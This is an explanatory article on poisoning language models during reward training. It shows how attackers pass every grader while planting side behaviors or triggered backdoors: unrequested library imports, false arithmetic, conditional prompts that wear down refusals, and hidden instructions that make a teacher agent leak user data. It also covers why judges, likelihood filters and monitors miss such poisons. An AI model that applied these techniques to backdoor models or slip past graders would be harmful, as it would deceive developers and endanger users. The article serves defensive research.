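# Adaptive poisons that satisfy every grader: attacks on behavior that reward checks leave open

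## Reward training and the places a poison can enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the material a machine-learning model learns from. With language models, the classic target is text that the model learns to imitate. Developers now also train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. A poison aimed at this training has to get past the scoring software. One way is to meet every requirement the software checks and put the attacker's behavior in a part of the work it doesn't check. Most research on such attacks dates from 2025 and 2026.

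In an example coding task, the prompt asks for a function that takes a list of dated payments and returns the total for each month. The model opens two starter files, tries out some code and submits a dozen lines of Python. Three graders check the function. The first runs unit tests, which call the function on fixed inputs and compare its output with the expected answers. The second compares the function's output on random inputs with that of a reference solution. The third is a language model that uses a short rubric to judge whether the function does what the prompt asked and whether a colleague could follow it. All three rightly pass the function, because the totals are correct. However, its first line imports a small arithmetic library from a public package index, although the prompt didn't ask for the library and Python can add numbers without it.

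Even if the library is harmless today, its owner can publish a new version at any time, and programs that install the update will run whatever it contains. If a model habitually imports the library, the owner could run code in software whose users have never heard of it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, trained a habit of this kind into a small coding model, and the model still solved its tasks.

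### From an attempt to a changed model

The prompt, starter files, tools and three graders together make up the environment in which a model trains. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the prompt to handing in the function, and the reward is the score the graders give it. People in the industry use "environment" more loosely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research institute Epoch AI, found that some use the word for a container with one task and others for a collection with many. Their examples range from a code repository with a failing test to a replica of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing.

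Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from checks such as unit tests or the matching of a final answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. An older approach first trains a separate model on people's preferences between answers and takes the reward from that model. RLVR drops the preference model and bases the reward only on whether the work passes. The rubric-reading grader in the payments example stretches the word "verifiable" somewhat, since its verdict is a judgment, but Barber and Denain describe both kinds of grader as ordinary practice. Suppose that a rollout earns 1 if all three graders pass it and 0 otherwise.

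The usual way to train on such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each step, the model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, such as eight at the payments function. If five pass and three fail, the average reward is 0.625. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, scaled by the spread of rewards in the group, so it is positive for passing rollouts and negative for failing ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the five passing rollouts a little more probable and the text of the three failing ones a little less. This adjustment is the model update, and the updated model makes the next group of attempts.

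The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the advantage depends entirely on how a completion (the text the model produces) compares with others for the same prompt. Developers therefore often sample many attempts per task; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. If all the attempts pass or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, and the model learns nothing from the task. For this reason, several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

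A rollout consists of tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, and in the basic version of GRPO every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. When a rollout passes, the line that sums the payments and the line that imports the library are reinforced equally, although only the first had anything to do with the pass. Blagoev and colleagues trace the weakness they exploit to this shared advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that rewards each step of a chain of reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues argue that their attack works even then, because a step's score still depends on a few features of the step rather than every word. Imports in failing rollouts are discouraged in the same way, so whether the import becomes a habit depends on which rollouts it appears in and how often.

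### What the attacker wants, and what limits the attacker

A poison here is anything an attacker puts into the training process to make the model learn a behavior the attacker has chosen. The behavior may show up everywhere, as when the model imports the library in any program that does arithmetic. It may also be a backdoor, which is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored model as one that follows a malicious policy if the trigger occurs anywhere in what it observes, and otherwise acts as a clean model would. An agent, meaning a model that browses pages and calls tools, also observes text that strangers wrote, so the trigger need not come from the user.

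A backdoor appeals to an attacker because tests without the trigger show nothing unusual. An untriggered habit is easier to notice, but it works without anyone supplying a trigger, which may be what the attacker wants in the case of the library.

Either way, the attacker aims to change what the model does after deployment without lowering any measured score. Blagoev and colleagues build this constraint into their definition of the attacker, who may pursue any departure from the model's expected safe behavior as long as performance on the reward does not suffer. The constraint helps conceal the attack, because a developer who sees scores drop will go looking for the cause. It also keeps training from removing the attacker's behavior, because a rollout that fails receives a negative advantage, and training then suppresses everything in it. For example, training would suppress an import that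 broke the monthly totals. The attacker therefore needs rollouts that do the task correctly to teach the model the side behavior (the property that no grader checks and that the attacker wants the model to learn).

This separates the problem from reward hacking, in which a model earns a pass without solving the task. Reward hacking is the better-known problem with graders, and the people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of a good environment. It remains common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that an audit of five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal found exploitable graders across many tasks, even without access to the graders' source code. A stricter grader is the natural fix for a false pass, but the payments example has no false pass. The function would still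 deserve its reward if the number of tests doubled.

An adaptive poison is one that an attacker who knows the checks designs to satisfy all of them. Attackers differ in how much they must know and how much of the training process they can tamper with.

### Who could introduce a poison

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a model's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is already settled here, so attackers differ mainly in capability, and four kinds of party have some capability to carry out the attack.

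| Party | What it controls | What it normally does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of environments | Prompts, starter files, tests and grading code | The model's own rollouts, and any graders the developer adds |
| Contributor of single tasks | A prompt, its starter files and often its tests | Grading code shared across tasks |
| Participant in shared training | The completions it submits, and in some set-ups the choice of prompts | The graders, though it can read them |
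| Compromised tool | What the tool returns to the model during a rollout | Prompts, tests and grading code, unless the tool also runs on the machines that hold them |

The supplier has the widest reach, and there are many suppliers. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 companies that sell reinforcement learning environments, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of replica websites, often for about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain report that a supplier can sell the same environment to several laboratories, and that an exclusive contract costs roughly four to five times as much. A poison in a non-exclusive environment could therefore reach more than one developer's models. Laboratories also reuse environments outside reinforcement learning, by collecting successful rollouts and training models to imitate them. An unrequested import in a passing rollout would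 then be used in training a second time, as part of an example to imitate.

Single tasks come from a larger and less visible group of people. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to estimates that Barber and Denain collected. Contractors do much of the work, and suppliers struggle to supervise them. One researcher asked how anyone could be sure that contractors were not using language models to write the tasks. The company Prime Intellect also pays bounties for environments. Contributors like these may control no grading code, but they may still be able to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted one that weakened a model's refusals. They changed less than 2 percent of the training data and left the grader as it was.

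*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO with rule-based rewards essentially robust to the poisoning of preference data, because the process uses no outside preference labels. That is true of preference labels, but attackers can still tamper with RLVR through its prompts, tests and starter files, and Guo and colleagues needed only the prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning* also assumes that one trusted operator runs all of training, and it doesn't consider the case in which outsiders generate the rollouts.

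Blagoev and colleagues study that case. In shared, or decentralized, training, many participants each run a copy of the model, generate completions and exchange them as text. Every participant then scores the pooled completions and updates its own copy. A dishonest participant cannot alter anyone else's graders or weights, but it can submit correct completions that carry something extra, and the honest participants' graders will reward them. This is the narrowest form of access in the table, yet the researchers got several behaviors into the honest participants' models by controlling a quarter of the completions. Laboratories that keep training in-house do not face this route directly, but the experiment is still relevant to them because it isolates what a model can learn from correct completions when no grader has been tampered with.

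A tool can do harm from inside a rollout. In the simplest case, described in the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), an agent finds that using a malicious third-party tool leads to high reward, and training reinforces its use. Boisvert and colleagues tested a related route, in which a compromised page or tool output misleads a "teacher" agent while it collects demonstrations, and a second model then learns from them. Their experiments mainly concern training by imitation, so they show that the route exists but not how well it works when the model learns only from reward. They also examined an earlier entry point, where the publisher of a base model releases it with a backdoor already inside. They report that later reward training with GRPO improved the agent's ordinary work but left an implanted backdoor in place.

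Compromised software can also reach a supplier's own machines. In the spring of 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported for *Fortune* that Mercor was among the companies affected. Mercor provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Barber and Denain list it among the data companies that now also sell environments. The malicious code harvested credentials, and a second group later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. Nolan describes a theft and doesn't mention altered training tasks. Still, an intruder whose stolen credentials allow changes to a supplier's files could do much of what the table lists for a supplier.

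Guarding one of these entrances does little to protect the others. A developer might read every line of purchased grading code and learn nothing about a tool that misbehaves only during rollouts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The strength of this result depends on how cleanly real systems divide into layers, and the survey also describes attacks that cross them, but the theorem is still a reasonable warning against relying on a single inspection.

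The graders look like a better place to defend against poisoning, because every rollout has to pass them before training rewards it, whichever party tampered with the task. A developer could write some of the graders in-house, have different people build the rest, and give a reward only when all of them agree. The payments function, with its import in the first line, met that standard. Does agreement among graders rule out a poison of this kind?

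## What graders leave unchecked

Agreement among graders covers only the properties they check, and two rollouts can match in all of those and differ in others. Machine-learning researchers had earlier found the same problem with test sets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other kinds of data, even though the developer treats them as interchangeable because their test scores are similar.

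In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The wider spread means that the training task didn't determine a model's accuracy on pixelated photographs, so it depended on the seed. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

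The same paper shows the cause in a simpler case. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a five-day infectious period gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day period. The two pairs of values fit early case counts equally well but lead to different epidemics. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fit the early counts identically but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart.

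In these experiments, arbitrary details of training picked one model from among the equals. A poison lets an attacker do the picking.

### The class of equally graded outputs

The definition carries over from test sets to graders. Let y be an output, such as the text of the payments function, and let φ(y) be its checked features, meaning every property of y that affects at least one grader's verdict. For the payments function, φ(y) contains the unit-test results, the agreement with the reference solution on random inputs, and whatever in the text affects the rubric grader's verdict. The reward depends only on φ(y), so if φ(y) = φ(y′), the two outputs get the same reward even if they differ in other ways. All outputs with the same φ form one class, and a side behavior is a property that can differ between two members of a class.

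Here is some of what can vary among payments functions that pass all three graders:

| Property | Two versions with the same grade | When the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Uses Python's own arithmetic, or an outside library | The library's owner changes it |
| Error handling | Stops at a malformed date, or silently skips it | Real records contain mistakes |
| Comments | Explains the code, or explains it and recommends a product | A person or another model reads the code |
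| Algorithm | Goes through the list once, or once for every month | The list grows long |
| Security | Treats the date as text, or runs the text as code | A stranger can supply the dates |
| Untested inputs | Subtracts refunds, or ignores them | A customer gets a refund |

The boundaries of the class are less clear than the notation suggests. The second grader draws new random inputs each time, so over many rollouts it covers far more cases than the unit tests do. But if it draws only positive amounts, it will never test a refund. The rubric grader reads every line, including the import, but the import is a checked feature, and so part of φ, only if removing it would sometimes change the verdict. With a rubric about correctness and clarity, it probably wouldn't. Pointless comments might well change the verdict if they ran to hundreds of lines, but one extra line might not.

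Even models told to look for reward hacks miss many of them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) list 54 kinds of reward hack in coding work, some of which, such as poor solution quality and excessive comments, overlap with the table. They asked models to find these hacks in 517 coding rollouts that a language model had generated and software engineers had checked. On a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged rollouts one at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. Models did worst on hacks that required understanding what the code was for. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary rubric grader isn't told to look for hacks, as these models were.

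Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a related result about the training objective. RLVR maximizes the total probability that the model gives to accepted outputs. A model that produces only accepted outputs reaches the maximum of 1, whether it always writes the same one or chooses evenly among all of them. Lochab and colleagues therefore call the objective "fundamentally underspecified." In the payments example, a model that always imports the library and a model that never does can both have a perfect score. The result concerns only the reward, so another term in the objective, such as a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, can favor one model over the other.

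### Wrong solutions, unwanted extras and triggers

In reward hacking, a wrong solution passes the grader. For example, a payments function might ignore refunds, which the prompt asked it to handle, and still pass because no test includes one. A solution can also be correct but contain something unwanted, like the import. With a backdoor, the unwanted part appears only when the trigger is present.

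Adding a refund to the tests makes the error part of φ, so the wrong function fails. More tests of the totals would still not catch the import. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in RLVR, separates verifier error from specification error in rewards from rubrics and model judges, and notes that a better judge fixes only verifier error. The import is a specification error, since a flawless judge of the existing rubric would still pass it.

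A trigger also makes the attack harder to catch. Even if the developer forbids unfamiliar imports, the model complies on prompts without the trigger. A grader scores one output at a time, but the fault lies in how the model's responses differ across prompts. The kind of reward that Guo and colleagues studied gives an attacker particularly wide latitude because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. φ excludes everything the model writes before that answer.

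In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often wrong solutions pass the tests in real training data. Rajan examined rollouts used to train the open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. In each one, an agent repaired a bug that the makers of the data had inserted into a code repository. The makers kept only rollouts whose repaired code passed the task's tests, so the tests served as a reward, although SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from the rollouts by imitation. Rajan excluded patches identical to the known correct fix and obtained results for 873 of the others, one per task. For each task, a language model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the correct fix. Although all 873 patches had passed their tests, 169 (19.4 percent) behaved differently from the fix on an input described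 in the bug report.

This is an upper bound on the share of wrong solutions that the comparison found, because a different result can still be correct. A model reviewed the 169 cases and judged 91 harmless, for instance because only the order or formatting of the output differed. It judged 60 wrong, or 6.9 percent of the 873, and a second model's review puts the share between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. No person labeled the cases. One wrong patch made an exception for the exact path the test checked, and another removed security checks from a login service. The same method gave 5.4 percent for a second training set and 2.3 percent for a sample from a third.

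Another figure from the audit is more relevant to poisoning. Of the 873 passing patches, 60.7 percent behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input of any kind. Most of these patches didn't appear to be wrong when reviewed, since a bug report usually allows several repairs. The figure roughly indicates how much passing solutions vary in one respect, their behavior on inputs outside the tests. It also means that a developer can't treat every departure from a reference solution as a sign of tampering, because most honest patches would be flagged too.

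A stronger attacker can exploit more of what a grader leaves unchecked. Rajan also asked models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by writing patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Against the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8 percent. Both models saw the first lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 percent.

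Stricter tests would close many of these gaps, but language models don't yet write them reliably. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9 percent) failed on the correct patch. Some had simple faults, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. In training, such a test would deny reward to correct work. Rajan caught the faults by running every test against the known fix, and a later round with this check produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data. The method needs both a correct fix to compare with and a wrong patch to block, so it can't be applied to a correct function with an extra import, which provides no wrong patch.

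A monitor can't detect undeserved passes from the record of a training run alone, either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a monitor that can see every prompt, output, grade and weight update. They compare a world in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are wrong. The grader gives the same grades in both worlds, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. The monitor must therefore reach the same conclusion in both worlds, and it will be wrong in one of them. They also prove that no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong outputs without losing correct ones. Overcoming these limits requires labels from outside the record, such as audits of some accepted outputs.

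The proof is about correctness, but it relies only on correctness having no influence on the grades beyond what the grader sees. The same reasoning applies if the label is "free of the attacker's extra". Detection can still be possible, because the result covers only monitors that have no independent information about which outputs are bad. For example, a developer who already distrusts unfamiliar libraries can search the recorded outputs for them.

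### The theory of incomplete objectives

Underspecification means that the graders permit a side behavior. Two well-known theoretical results are relevant to the separate question of whether optimization pushes a model toward one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the machine can't raise them all without limit. The first theorem states that if the machine's optimization settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose that an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would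 increase the proxy, so the optimization hadn't settled.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. Roughly, extreme states must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

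Some properties of code fit this model. Checking inputs for errors takes extra lines, and a model with a limit on its output length might drop those lines to make room for work that the tests reward. Training could gradually remove such a property without any attacker. The import is different, because adding it to a correct function frees no resource that the model could use to score higher. The theorem assumes that every attribute uses some of the shared resource, so it doesn't apply to a property that can be preserved without using any.

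Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe an "efficient" machine, which makes no change that it could shrink or undo without lowering the proxy. By their definition, such a machine would leave an omitted attribute as it was if doing so didn't lower the proxy. GRPO isn't efficient in this sense, because it reinforces the import along with the rest of a passing rollout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding all omitted attributes fixed would remove the danger, but they concede this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown.

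Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do not assume the shared resource. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, meaning the rule by which a system chooses its actions, raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. Yet a robot that cleans only the attic and the bedroom earns a proxy reward of 2, the same as a robot that cleans all three rooms. The definition ignores such ties, so a proxy can be unhackable in this sense and still let the robot leave the kitchen dirty. A side behavior that doesn't change the proxy reward produces the same kind of tie.

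The proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, as language models do when they choose their words. If a robot always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, its expected proxy reward is 1.9 and its expected true reward is 2.9. Switching to always cleaning the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all random policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help.

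Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a length limit can meet these conditions if the state includes all the text so far. The theorem applies no matter how hard the omitted property is to satisfy, so it also covers the import. A model that passes slightly more often and always imports the library scores higher with the graders but is worse for the developer. But the theorem shows only that such a model exists, not whether training would produce it, and Skalse and colleagues note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

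*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by comparing the trained model with a starting model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting model, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under the *Correlated Proxies* definition, a poison can succeed without reward hacking. Suppose that the true reward is the pass rate minus 0.2 if the model always imports the library. Training raises the pass rate from 60 to 90 percent and instills the import, so the attacker succeeds. But the true reward also rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so no reward hacking has occurred.

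## Poisons that keep the grade and change the behavior

An adaptive poison meets three conditions. The rollouts that carry the side behavior solve the task, every grader passes them, and training makes the side behavior more likely than it would be in a run without the poison. This comparison is needed because a model may sometimes import an unfamiliar library even without an attacker. For a backdoor, the comparison covers only inputs that contain the trigger.

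The payments function with its import solves the task and passes every grader. But graders that ignore the import don't make it more common, so an attacker who wants that needs some connection between the import and the reward.

### Where the side behavior gets its reward

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts of the payments task, and four of them import the library. Three of the four with the import pass, and so do three of the four without it. The average reward is 0.75, so before scaling, each pass has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Training reinforces the import in the three rollouts that pass and discourages it in the one that fails, and the effects cancel because 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

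Now suppose all four rollouts with the import pass, but only two of the four without it. The average is still 0.75. The rollouts with the import have an average advantage of 0.25, and the others have −0.25, so training makes the import more common.

Let q be the share of rollouts that show the side behavior, p₁ their pass rate, and p₀ the pass rate of the rest. The average advantage of the rollouts with the behavior, before scaling, is (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀). This is zero if the pass rates are equal. They may differ by chance in a single group, but those differences average out over many groups. If q is zero, training has no side behavior to reinforce. An attacker therefore has to make the behavior appear in some rollouts and make those rollouts earn a higher average reward than the rest. The difference in reward can be small, because its effect compounds over many updates.

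The extra reward can come from four sources:

| Source of reward | How it would work for the import | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bonus | One grader adds a little to the score of any function with the import | Grading code |
| Correlated tasks | Models solve the chosen tasks more often with the library than without it | The selection of tasks |
| Supplied completions | The attacker submits correct functions that contain the import | Some of the completions used in training |
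| Conditional prompts | The prompt makes the import a condition of earning the reward | Prompts |

A hidden bonus makes the import a checked feature, but only in the attacker's own grader. It also works only if a pass earns less than the maximum score, since otherwise the bonus can't raise it. The other three sources work even if every grader is honest. Correlated tasks tie the reward to the side behavior less strictly than conditional prompts do, because a model can still solve a correlated task without the behavior, whereas under a conditional prompt it would get no reward.

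### Correct completions with something extra

Blagoev and colleagues tested supplied completions in the shared training described earlier. They used two small open Qwen2.5 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. One solved school math problems in words, and the other, a coding model, solved math problems by writing Python. One of the four participants was dishonest. Each update used 32 prompts with 12 completions per prompt, and a completion earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran every experiment for 100 iterations with five random seeds and measured what the honest participants' models produced.

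The attacks targeted four behaviors. The first was including a fixed, harmless phrase in the model's reasoning, which appeared in almost 100 percent of the honest models' outputs after about 40 iterations. The second was repeating a false arithmetic fact, which leveled off at around 90 percent. The third was using the attacker's library of basic arithmetic functions, which reached just over 50 percent. The last attack aimed to waste computing time, and it more than doubled the length of the honest models' outputs.

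The figure for the library probably understates how often the import appeared. Many problems needed none of the library's functions, and Blagoev and colleagues counted a program as a failed attack if it imported the library without using it. An attacker who owns the library might need only the import.

Some of the four attacks lowered the victims' performance. The grader passed the solutions containing false arithmetic because their final answers were correct. But the honest models then applied the false fact to new problems, and their accuracy dropped sharply on held-out questions that required that sum. Blagoev and colleagues also report a "significant drop" in the honest models' training reward during the library attack, and a slight drop with the inserted phrase. They suspect that the way participants shared prompts played a part, but they have no strong evidence for this. Although every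 completion the attacker submitted could earn full reward, a developer who compared the library run with a clean one might have noticed the problem.

The attacker's influence also depended on how the group divided the work. When each participant picked its own prompts and wrote all the completions for them, the false arithmetic was only slightly less successful after the attacker's share of the work fell. When all participants answered the same prompts, the inserted phrase failed to spread if the attacker supplied very few of the completions.

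The formula above explains why the other completions in a group matter. If the attacker's completions always pass and all the others fail, the attacker's total influence on the group, after scaling, is √(q(1 − q)). This is greatest when half the completions are poisoned, and at one fifth it is still 80 percent of that maximum. As honest completions also pass more often, p₀ rises toward p₁ and the influence shrinks. Blagoev and colleagues saw signs of this with 3-billion-parameter models, which were better at the tasks. The attacks still worked, but most took longer to succeed. Supplied completions therefore have the most effect on tasks the model often fails, which are also the tasks a developer hopes it will learn from.

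### Filters on the supplied completions

Of the defenses that Blagoev and colleagues tried, a likelihood check took the least compute. Each honest participant runs incoming completions through its own copy of the model and rejects any completion containing a token that isn't among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the inserted phrase and the library. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, presumably because the wrong digit was among the 50 most likely tokens. It couldn't stop the long answers either, because the attacker had made them by querying the trained model many times and submitting its longest correct answers. The check also requires all participants to hold the same model.

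Their other main defense was a judge, a separate 14-billion-parameter language model instructed to look for errors and for malicious or irrelevant content. A completion earned its reward only if both the answer check and the judge accepted it, so the judge was a redundant grader. It completely blocked the phrase and the library. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers, and the researchers suggest a length limit for each task.

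They also measured how often different judges accepted poisoned completions and honest ones. The honest ones were reference solutions from the math dataset. Except where noted, the judges wrote a criticism before deciding.

| Judge | Accepted false arithmetic | Accepted inserted phrase | Accepted honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
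| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in training was strict, but it rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The largest judge accepted nearly all of those and caught almost all the false arithmetic, yet it let through more than a third of the completions with the inserted phrase. Its written criticisms often didn't flag the phrase as irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models may focus on the details of the task and ignore what lies outside it. A larger judge is therefore not always safer, even when its instructions tell it to look for exactly the kind of fault the attacker introduced.

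Letting each model judge incoming completions itself did not work. In the early iterations, the models rarely gave a clear verdict. Later they accepted everything, because training rewarded them for good completions but not for correct verdicts.

A developer can also try to stop the model from changing too much by adding a KL penalty, which penalizes the statistical distance between the model being trained and a reference model, the fixed version from which training started. The researchers repeated the inserted-phrase attack with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection and impaired ordinary learning, although one attack at two weights is too little evidence to show what such penalties do in general.

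Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that they designed none of their attacks with a defense in mind. They expect that an attacker who knew about the judge might find wording that gets it to accept a poisoned completion, but they leave testing this to future work. Their attacks were therefore adapted to the answer check but not to the judge or the likelihood check. Each filter's two successes came against an attacker who didn't know it was there, which is a much easier test than security researchers normally demand.

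### Prompts that make the reward conditional

At the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Guo and colleagues presented an attack that uses conditional prompts and leaves the grader untouched. Each poisoned prompt combines a harmful request with a problem whose answer can be checked, and is set up so that a model that refuses the request also loses the reward for the problem.

This works only if the model sometimes complies, since training can't reinforce answers that never appear. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes harmful answers rare, but repeated sampling still produces them. The reward then makes them more common.

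They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of about 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, making up 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the data. They trained five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on each subject. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share, and larger clean datasets gave little protection.

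With the trigger present, the poisoned models produced harmful output for 60 to 76 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and subject. Models trained only on the clean data did so for 11 to 26 percent. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts at a request produced harmful output, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the cleanly trained models' score. Their accuracy on the subject itself was never more than 0.4 points lower and was sometimes higher.

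Part of the effect comes from the trigger text rather than from training. Guo and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tests of harmful requests. The untouched model complied with 2, 23 and 17 percent of requests, and adding the trigger raised these figures to 18, 31 and 21 percent. After poisoned training on math, the model complied with 59, 65 and 72 percent when the trigger was present, so training accounts for most of the increase.

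They also compared the attack with supervised poisoning, in which the model imitates examples of harmful answers that follow a trigger. Both attacks used 200 poisoned examples on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Measure | Untouched model | Supervised poisoning | Poisoned RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output, familiar kinds of request | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Harmful output, new kinds of request | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
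| Safety score without the trigger (higher is safer) | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | 45.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |

Supervised poisoning needed less data, and 50 examples were enough to reach 67 percent on familiar requests. But it damaged the model in ways ordinary tests could reveal, and carried over less well to new kinds of request, such as harmful tasks for agents. Guo and colleagues argue that imitation ties the harmful answers to particular prompts, whereas reward changes how the model selects a response. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two attacks also used very different triggers.

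The researchers then tried four defenses on the trained model. Appending a tuned string of tokens to the prompt left the rate of harmful output at 62 percent, and adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests left it at 57 percent. CleanGen compares the model's token choices with those of a second model and replaces suspicious ones, and CROW briefly retrains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. These two defenses cut the rate to 29 and 24 percent after supervised poisoning, but left it at 57 and 61 percent after poisoned RLVR.

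None of these defenses acts during reward training, and Guo and colleagues didn't add a grader that checks the whole response for harm. Such a grader might well have rejected the completions the attack relies on, because their harmful part is plainly visible. So the experiment doesn't show that the same poison would pass a set of graders that check the whole response.

Another weakness is the trigger, which Guo and colleagues concede has to be long. This makes the poisoned prompts easier to find than those of a supervised poison with a one-word trigger. They also consider the method impractical for tasks such as classification, and have shown it only for breaking down refusals. The attack did carry over to a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. Harmful output from that model reached 84 percent after training on math, and the rate rose slightly as the reasoning got longer.

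### Environments that taint demonstrations

In their experiments with demonstrations, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a page or tool output that led the teacher agent to leak user data, and a smaller "student" model learned from the records. This attack resembles poisoning through supplied completions, because a developer who collects demonstrations also selects the ones that look successful. In the web experiment, one model assigned a goal to each recorded session and another kept only the sessions that served their goal well, so a poisoned session had to get past both.

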